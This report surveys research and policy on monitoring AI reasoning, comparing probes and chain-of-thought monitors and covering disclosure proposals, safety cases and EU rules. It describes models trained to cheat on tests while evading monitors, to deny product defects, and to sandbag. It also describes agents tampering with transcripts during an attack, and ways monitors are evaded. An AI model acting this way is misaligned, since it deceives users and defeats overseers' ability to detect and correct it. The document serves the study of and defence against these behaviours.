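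Some of the models did not follow hints initially. On mathematics, adding the correct answer to the prompt lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four models to use hints, which raised CODI's accuracy with the hint to 94.5% and left its accuracy without one almost unchanged. They saved versions of the models throughout this training, so the results cover models that relied on hints to different degrees.

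They compared these monitors:

- **Exact match** flags every answer that agrees with the hint.
- **Prompted model** is Qwen3-14B, which reads the question, the hint and the written reasoning. It gets instructions but no labelled examples.
- **Trained text monitor** is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. It reads the question and the visible output, sometimes with a translation of the latent steps from the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder.
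- **Probe** uses attention pooling over the activations at the answer tokens, in six layers.

The tables show the average AUROC on questions from the same datasets as the training data. These figures are the scores on new datasets minus the published changes, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Mathematics | No reasoning | Written | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
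| Prompted model | – | 0.88 | – | – |
| Trained on visible text | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Trained with logit lens | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Trained with decoder | – | – | – | 0.83 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

| Common sense | No reasoning | Written | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Prompted model | – | 0.67 | – | – |
| Trained on visible text | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
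| Trained with logit lens | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Trained with decoder | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The probe was the most consistent monitor. On mathematics it did about equally well regardless of how the model reasoned, and on common-sense tasks it was clearly the best monitor for every model except SIM-CoT. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well they could monitor a model in their tests depended more on the task and on access to the model's activations than on whether the reasoning was written or latent.

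### When written or translated steps help

On mathematics problems, reading the chain of thought worked as well as probing because a hinted answer often contradicted the working. In one case, the model calculated 16 ÷ 20 × 100 = 80 and then wrote "The answer is: 60". The final answer disagreed with the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of other cases.

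Common-sense questions leave more room for a plausible justification. The reasoning did not mention the chosen option in 26% of cases where the hint had changed the answer and 7% of the others. To test whether this explained the weaker results, Ferreira and colleagues forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from a random question. This raised the text monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

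Translations of the latent steps followed the same pattern, helping the text monitor more on mathematics than on common sense. On mathematics, the logit lens often recovered numbers from the calculation, and including them in the monitor's input brought its score close to its score on written reasoning. SIM-CoT's decoder, which had learned to write whole steps, helped much less because its output was often repetitive. On common sense, neither translation made much difference. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, SIM-CoT correctly chose Fort Knox, but its decoder produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" three times. For CODI, the probe scored 0.14 higher than the monitor with the logit lens.

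Most of this evidence comes from the end of the process, because the probe used the answer tokens. A separate test gave the monitors only the reasoning. For mathematics, reading the text mostly worked better than probing it when the model reasoned in writing, but when the model reasoned in vectors, probing them worked better than reading their translation. Scores on common sense were generally lower, so a monitor that has to act before the model answers would have less information to use.

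### New questions

Ferreira and colleagues then tried the same monitors on datasets they had not trained on. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the probes lost at most 0.05. On SIQA, which asks about social situations, they did much worse:

| Model's reasoning | Probe on SVAMP | Probe on SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.53 |

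For SIM-CoT on SIQA, the probe did barely better than chance and worse than checking whether the answer matched the hint, which scored 0.63. A developer who had tested the probe only on questions like those in its training data would not have expected this.

### What the probe may have detected

The monitors may have partly detected which questions were hard. Since every hint was correct, Y = 1 means the model would have got the question wrong without the hint. A monitor can therefore score well by detecting when a weak model gives the right answer to a difficult question. This would explain how a text monitor reached 0.87 on mathematics when the model wrote no reasoning.

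The labels record the hint's causal effect, because they come from running the model with and without the hint. But a probe might also predict that effect from question difficulty alone, by picking up the model's uncertainty. Testing the probe on questions of equal difficulty would help show how much it detects beyond difficulty.

### From a hint to a plan

The experiment's models had only 1 billion parameters and had been trained to follow hints, but these limits are less serious than they look because related tests on larger models that reason in text also found a signal in the activations. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested models of 4 to 8 billion parameters without training them to follow hints. Before the model had written anything, probes detected a hint's influence about as well as GPT-5-nano did from the full chain of thought, and after the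 model had finished reasoning, they did better. However, the paper left out cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, which are the easiest for a text monitor, so its result shows only that probes can help when the text omits the hint.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a similar test on models of up to several hundred billion parameters, with the reasoning removed. Their best probes were almost perfect on Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, even though they were trained on other kinds of falsehood. A simpler method was also almost perfect on these models. The researchers asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without help, then compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no".

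Detecting a plan is harder than detecting the use of a hint. An experimenter can get a reliable label for every question by removing the hint and running the model again, but has no equivalent way to remove a plan to sabotage a project and leave everything else unchanged. Developers would have to train probes on staged examples, and the results from Cooney and colleagues show that such probes may not transfer to behaviour a model has learned in training. A plan may also unfold over many actions, with no single answer token to probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues created a place to probe by asking the agent a question after each step, but they did not try this on a model that reasons in vectors.

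There is some evidence that probes can detect misbehaviour in latent reasoning. Ramjee (2026), cited by Ferreira and colleagues, built a backdoor into a Coconut-style model. Probes on the model's continuous thoughts detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked harmless. A planted backdoor, like a hint, gives the researcher clean labels.

Ferreira and colleagues' probes had about the same AUROC on mathematics as McKenzie and colleagues' probes had on high-stakes prompts. They too might therefore miss many cases in practice unless the developer accepted more false alarms.

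### What a chain of thought offers without labels

On mathematics, the prompted model scored 0.88 by reading the chain of thought, close to the 0.91 of a probe trained on labelled examples. On common-sense tasks it scored only 0.67, and training a text monitor on labels raised this by just 0.01. Only the probe did clearly better, because the written reasoning there contained little evidence.

The prompted model still had help, since its instructions included the hint and described signs that the monitored model had relied on it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that probes cover only what developers chose in advance. A prompted model with more open-ended instructions could notice unexpected problems. Reading translated latent steps might offer a similar advantage, but Ferreira and colleagues used translations only with monitors trained on labelled examples, not with a prompted monitor.

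Readable reasoning also helps researchers label the examples. In the tests of trained lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the model's chain of thought revealed what it was hiding. This is partly why a language model that read the chain of thought did best on them, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a chain-of-thought monitor to select lies about hidden goals. If models stopped reasoning in text, researchers would need another way to identify lies before they could train or test a probe.

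## Proposals for keeping hidden reasoning open to oversight

Nobody can yet read hidden reasoning reliably, so several proposals are meant to keep more of it in text, or at least to make companies tell outsiders how much has moved out of text. Others address what evidence would justify using a model whose reasoning people can only partly read, and what the law should require of its developer.

### Disclosing and limiting hidden depth

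On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies do the following:

- Report the rough opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, and have outsiders verify the figures.
- Share evidence about monitorability regularly, for example every six months. Third-party experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish what they find.
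- Publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning. It would explain which designs the company considers risky, what test results would clear them, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

"Near-frontier" covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. Redwood includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early in development.

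The monitorability evidence would ideally include stress tests. In one kind, an agent gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and has to complete the harmful one without a monitor noticing. Testers first tell the agent to evade the monitor, then search for the prompt that best helps it do so, then fine-tune it to succeed. The fine-tuning guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test.

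Companies may object that their architectures are trade secrets. Redwood accepts that its plan would reveal some intellectual property but thinks the public interest outweighs this. It also suggests that verifiers could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, with a way for staff to report false statements. Interviews should expose a false loop count, but they are less suited to settling which points in a computation count as readable, a choice that can change the calculated depth of some designs a thousandfold.

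A company could also keep its reported depth low while training a model to use that depth better. Redwood suggests a second measure that could reveal this, which compares a model's overall gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of scores from many benchmarks, with its gain without written reasoning. If models that gained 10 points overall have usually gained 6 without written reasoning, a new design that gained 10 overall and 15 without it would stand out, whatever its depth. This measure is harder to game through the choice of architecture, but it works only if the company seriously tries to train its models for the test.

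Unlike disclosure alone, a cap on depth would stop a company from building deeper models. Under a limit of 17,000, which no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds, the hypothetical 60-layer model with a depth of 5,160 could run all its layers three times per token (15,480) but not four (20,640). With 1,000 chained latent steps, its depth would be about 300 times the limit. A cap on the number of loops would be simpler to check but easier to get around, since a loop can contain four layers or sixty.

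*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a LessWrong discussion about restricting neuralese (a nickname for reasoning in vectors), compares limiting models' architecture with limiting their results. The opening post proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice, so a company could keep a looped model if the monitor could read the loops well enough.

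A commenter replied that companies should commit to not training such architectures at all. By the time a company can run the sabotage test, it has paid for the model and many employees want to release it, so disputes about the test will tend to be settled in favour of release. The tests also cover only behaviours that someone thought to look for. And a new architecture might make hidden reasoning improve faster from one model to the next without a sudden jump, so the evidence could arrive after the company has come to depend on the design. The original poster answers that getting a design withdrawn is easier once there is evidence that it does harm. Astra gives some support to the commenter's view, since OpenAI measured a clear loss of monitorability and released the model anyway. The two commitments are compatible, and the commenter suggests adopting both.

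In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit from readable models, but each developer fears losing to a competitor that gets the same performance more cheaply. The remedy depends on how the cost of keeping models readable (the "monitorability tax") compares with the benefit to society. Voluntary agreements might be enough if the tax is small, but a large one would probably require domestic law or an international agreement. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building ways to verify compliance now, whatever the size of the tax.

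### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Many developers leave the chain of thought out of the reward to protect it, but this does not fully work. Research listed by MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme, found that safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces such reasoning. Two changes to the training improved both monitorability and task performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also raise monitorability by itself, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this depends strongly on the training data.

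Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the reasoning directly, though not for how it looks to a monitor. For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the probability that the model gives the output, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be 0, because the chain would say nothing about the answer beyond what the prompt already did.

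The method ignores differences among the most informative quarter of chains, so the model has to improve the others. It also penalises the model for changing the outputs it gives for a given prompt and chain. Without that penalty, the model could get more reward by giving familiar words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they had trained to write shorter chains of reasoning. The second was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. The third was another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, trained on invented documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that could get it shut down. It denied defects to customers and obscured its reasons.

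| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short chains: lost monitorability recovered, science | – | 56.3% |
| Short chains: lost monitorability recovered, mathematics | – | 23.6% |
| Programming: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Product defects: explicit denials | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Product defects: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

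On science questions, the model with short chains kept about 80% of its reduction in token use. In programming, false alarms stayed rare, at 3.9%, but the monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the remaining cheating. Much of the improvement in programming came from the model writing correct code more often rather than describing its cheating more openly, which makes it harder to tell how much more honest its reasoning became.

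The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a linear probe's balanced accuracy at predicting whether a response would be safe rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. But on a test of ethical judgements, the chains of thought became about twice as long, which would make the model more expensive to run.

Reasoning can perfectly predict an action without explaining it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which introduced an earlier form of the objective, warns that the chain of thought could come to simply repeat the output. The agent with access to a bank account might write "I will now send $500 to this account" without mentioning that a web page told it to. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.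 They found no meaningful rise in controllability on science questions, but they have not yet tested whether the gains survive further training or pressure to evade monitors.

The objective is also less useful for latent reasoning, because it rewards information rather than readability. It could make continuous thoughts better predictors of the answer without making them easier to read. In text, the penalty helps preserve meanings that the model learned from human writing, but continuous thoughts have no such meanings. With generated pictures, the objective might make answers depend more on the pictures, which models often ignore, but the model could also meet it through details that people can't see. Nobody appears to have tried the objective on continuous thoughts or generated pictures.

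### Monitoring and logging more than text

Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. They say it could come from actions and activations, but that OpenAI has so far also relied on the chain of thought.

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows that investigators may have little besides transcripts to work from. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked into ways of altering their transcripts, and METR found small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

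To make that possible, a developer would have to save the activations or everything needed to rebuild them: the exact weights, the full token history, the loop settings and any random starting states. At Huginn's 3.4 gigabytes per 10,000 tokens, 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 4.4 terabytes. That is manageable for one investigation, but storing all of a popular service's traffic would be expensive. The logs would also have to be stored where the agents can't edit them.

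Pictures take much less space. The codes for a picture of 1,024 image tokens fit in under two kilobytes, though the developer also has to keep the decoder so that investigators can reconstruct the picture. Most of the cost would come from running a monitor on every picture.

Latent visual tokens are just as easy to save, but they can't be viewed directly as pictures, and a decoder trained to turn them into pictures might produce misleading ones. VideoLVR avoids this problem by restricting each latent step to a token from the original input.

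Better logs are of limited use without good ways to read them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quoted by Henry, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning the behaviour of large models acting as agents over long chains of thought.

Some sceptics think written reasoning was always too fragile to rely on. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* calls its readability a "happy accident" and notes that GPT-5 sometimes wrote illegible gibberish in its chain of thought. But monitoring written reasoning can still prevent harm while it remains readable. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, also quoted by Henry, says that the company's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside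 researchers work on ways to monitor and control newer architectures now, before written reasoning stops being useful.

### A safety case built on written reasoning

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes one that combines a capability test with a monitoring test. For example, to rule out a model copying itself out of the developer's control, evaluators would show that it can't do so without written reasoning, and that a monitor would notice any written reasoning about escaping. The chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful in every detail, but any catastrophe the model could cause without readable reasoning needs a separate argument.

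The capability test may overstate what a model can do without writing if evaluators block only the chain of thought, because the model may work through the problem in its reply to the user. The test may understate this ability if evaluators remove the extra token positions in which a model can compute silently.

Schulz recommends that the monitoring test give the model increasing help with hiding its reasoning. Evaluators explain the monitor to the model, suggest strategies, provide a private space for planning and search automatically for better prompts. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the model against the monitor. In the experiments Schulz cites, enough of this training let models evade the monitor completely. The developer therefore also has to argue that normal training applied much less pressure than that, but no one yet has a rigorous way to compare the two levels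 of pressure.

When a model reasons in images or latent tokens, removing the text does not remove all the reasoning. For each remaining channel, the developer has to either leave it on during the capability test or show that a monitor can read it.

| Channel | In the capability test | In the monitoring test |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Allow as many as the model can use in deployment | Read the states with a method checked at each layer |
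| Continuous thoughts | Allow as many as in deployment, and train the model to use them | Show that translations reveal dangerous plans even when the model tries to hide them |
| Generated pictures | Let the model draw but not write | Show the pictures to a monitor, and check whether clean copies change the model's behaviour |
| Latent visual tokens | Leave them on | Find a decoder that recovers plans, not just objects |

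Schulz accepts models like Coconut if someone can translate their hidden steps into a form that a monitor can read. Current translations are not reliable enough, so for now developers would have to leave most hidden channels on during the capability test. This approach works only while the model can't do anything catastrophic with those channels. The result also holds only for the settings tested, so a model that seems harmless with 8 loops might not be harmless with 32. Astra's jump in no-CoT capability shows how quickly a safe result can go out of date.

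Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is a problem for both tests. Schulz warns that a model could pretend to be unable to hide its reasoning, and could avoid actions that would earn it a reward even during reinforcement learning. Methods to prevent this existed when Schulz wrote, but nobody had shown that they worked. Latent reasoning probably makes sandbagging harder to spot, since a model that plans to fail doesn't have to write the plan down.

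Companies already use arguments of this kind in their reports on alignment risk. According to the opening post of the neuralese discussion, the most important one is that models cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage covertly. One commenter asks how that argument can still hold after monitoring failed in several serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, nobody had the monitor running, so a safety case should also include evidence that the monitor is on wherever the model runs.

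### What the law asks for

The European Union has the most specific rules. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm to send a report to the AI Office, which oversees such models, by the time they release a model. The report must cover changes that materially affect the risk of such harm, including a chain of thought that is less legible to humans and new architectures that materially improve capability or efficiency.

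Developers must also describe how a model's architecture differs from those of their earlier models. They must keep a detailed description for at least ten years after release and give it to the AI Office on request. Independent evaluators should get access to the model's chains of thought "if available". Public summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information, so they give outside researchers much less information than Redwood's plan would.

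These provisions fit hidden reasoning poorly. A looped model's text may be legible but contain less of the reasoning, while a model that reasons only in vectors has no chain of thought to give evaluators. The rule on new architectures may cover such models, but the code does not forbid hidden reasoning, limit it or set a way to measure it. The code is also voluntary. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission could start enforcing against them on 2 August 2026.

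In the United States, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of being open to scrutiny. They start from that year's incidents involving AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had reasoned in vectors, investigators would have had a list of actions but much less evidence of whether the agents had misunderstood their task or knew they were breaking in.

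However, the law does not currently treat an AI's reasoning as criminal intent. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that legal duties apply to persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break the law. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* adds that convicting a company in the United States or England requires a human with a guilty mind. Lawmakers could also make developers pay for harm regardless of the model's reasoning. Accountability therefore doesn't strictly depend on readable reasoning, but it can help show what caused the harm and whether the developer missed a warning. The EU code requires developers to report the root cause of serious incidents, which would be difficult if the decisive steps could not be read.

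### What companies have committed to

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No company appears to have publicly agreed to report its models' depth as Redwood proposes, or to accept a cap on loops or latent steps.

Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect chain-of-thought monitorability. Researchers at several leading companies signed the paper, but it did not bind their employers. Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that the signatories included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and that Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to evaluate and report the kind of change people were debating in Astra. Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026), published days after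 Astra's system card.

OpenAI voluntarily published the evidence that Astra was harder to monitor, and in April 2026 it released most of the datasets in its test suite and the scoring code (Guan, Wang et al., 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). There are also small precedents for outside review. After OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought during training, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. METR has also reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Redwood's plan would make such reviews regular and extend them to models that the companies never release.
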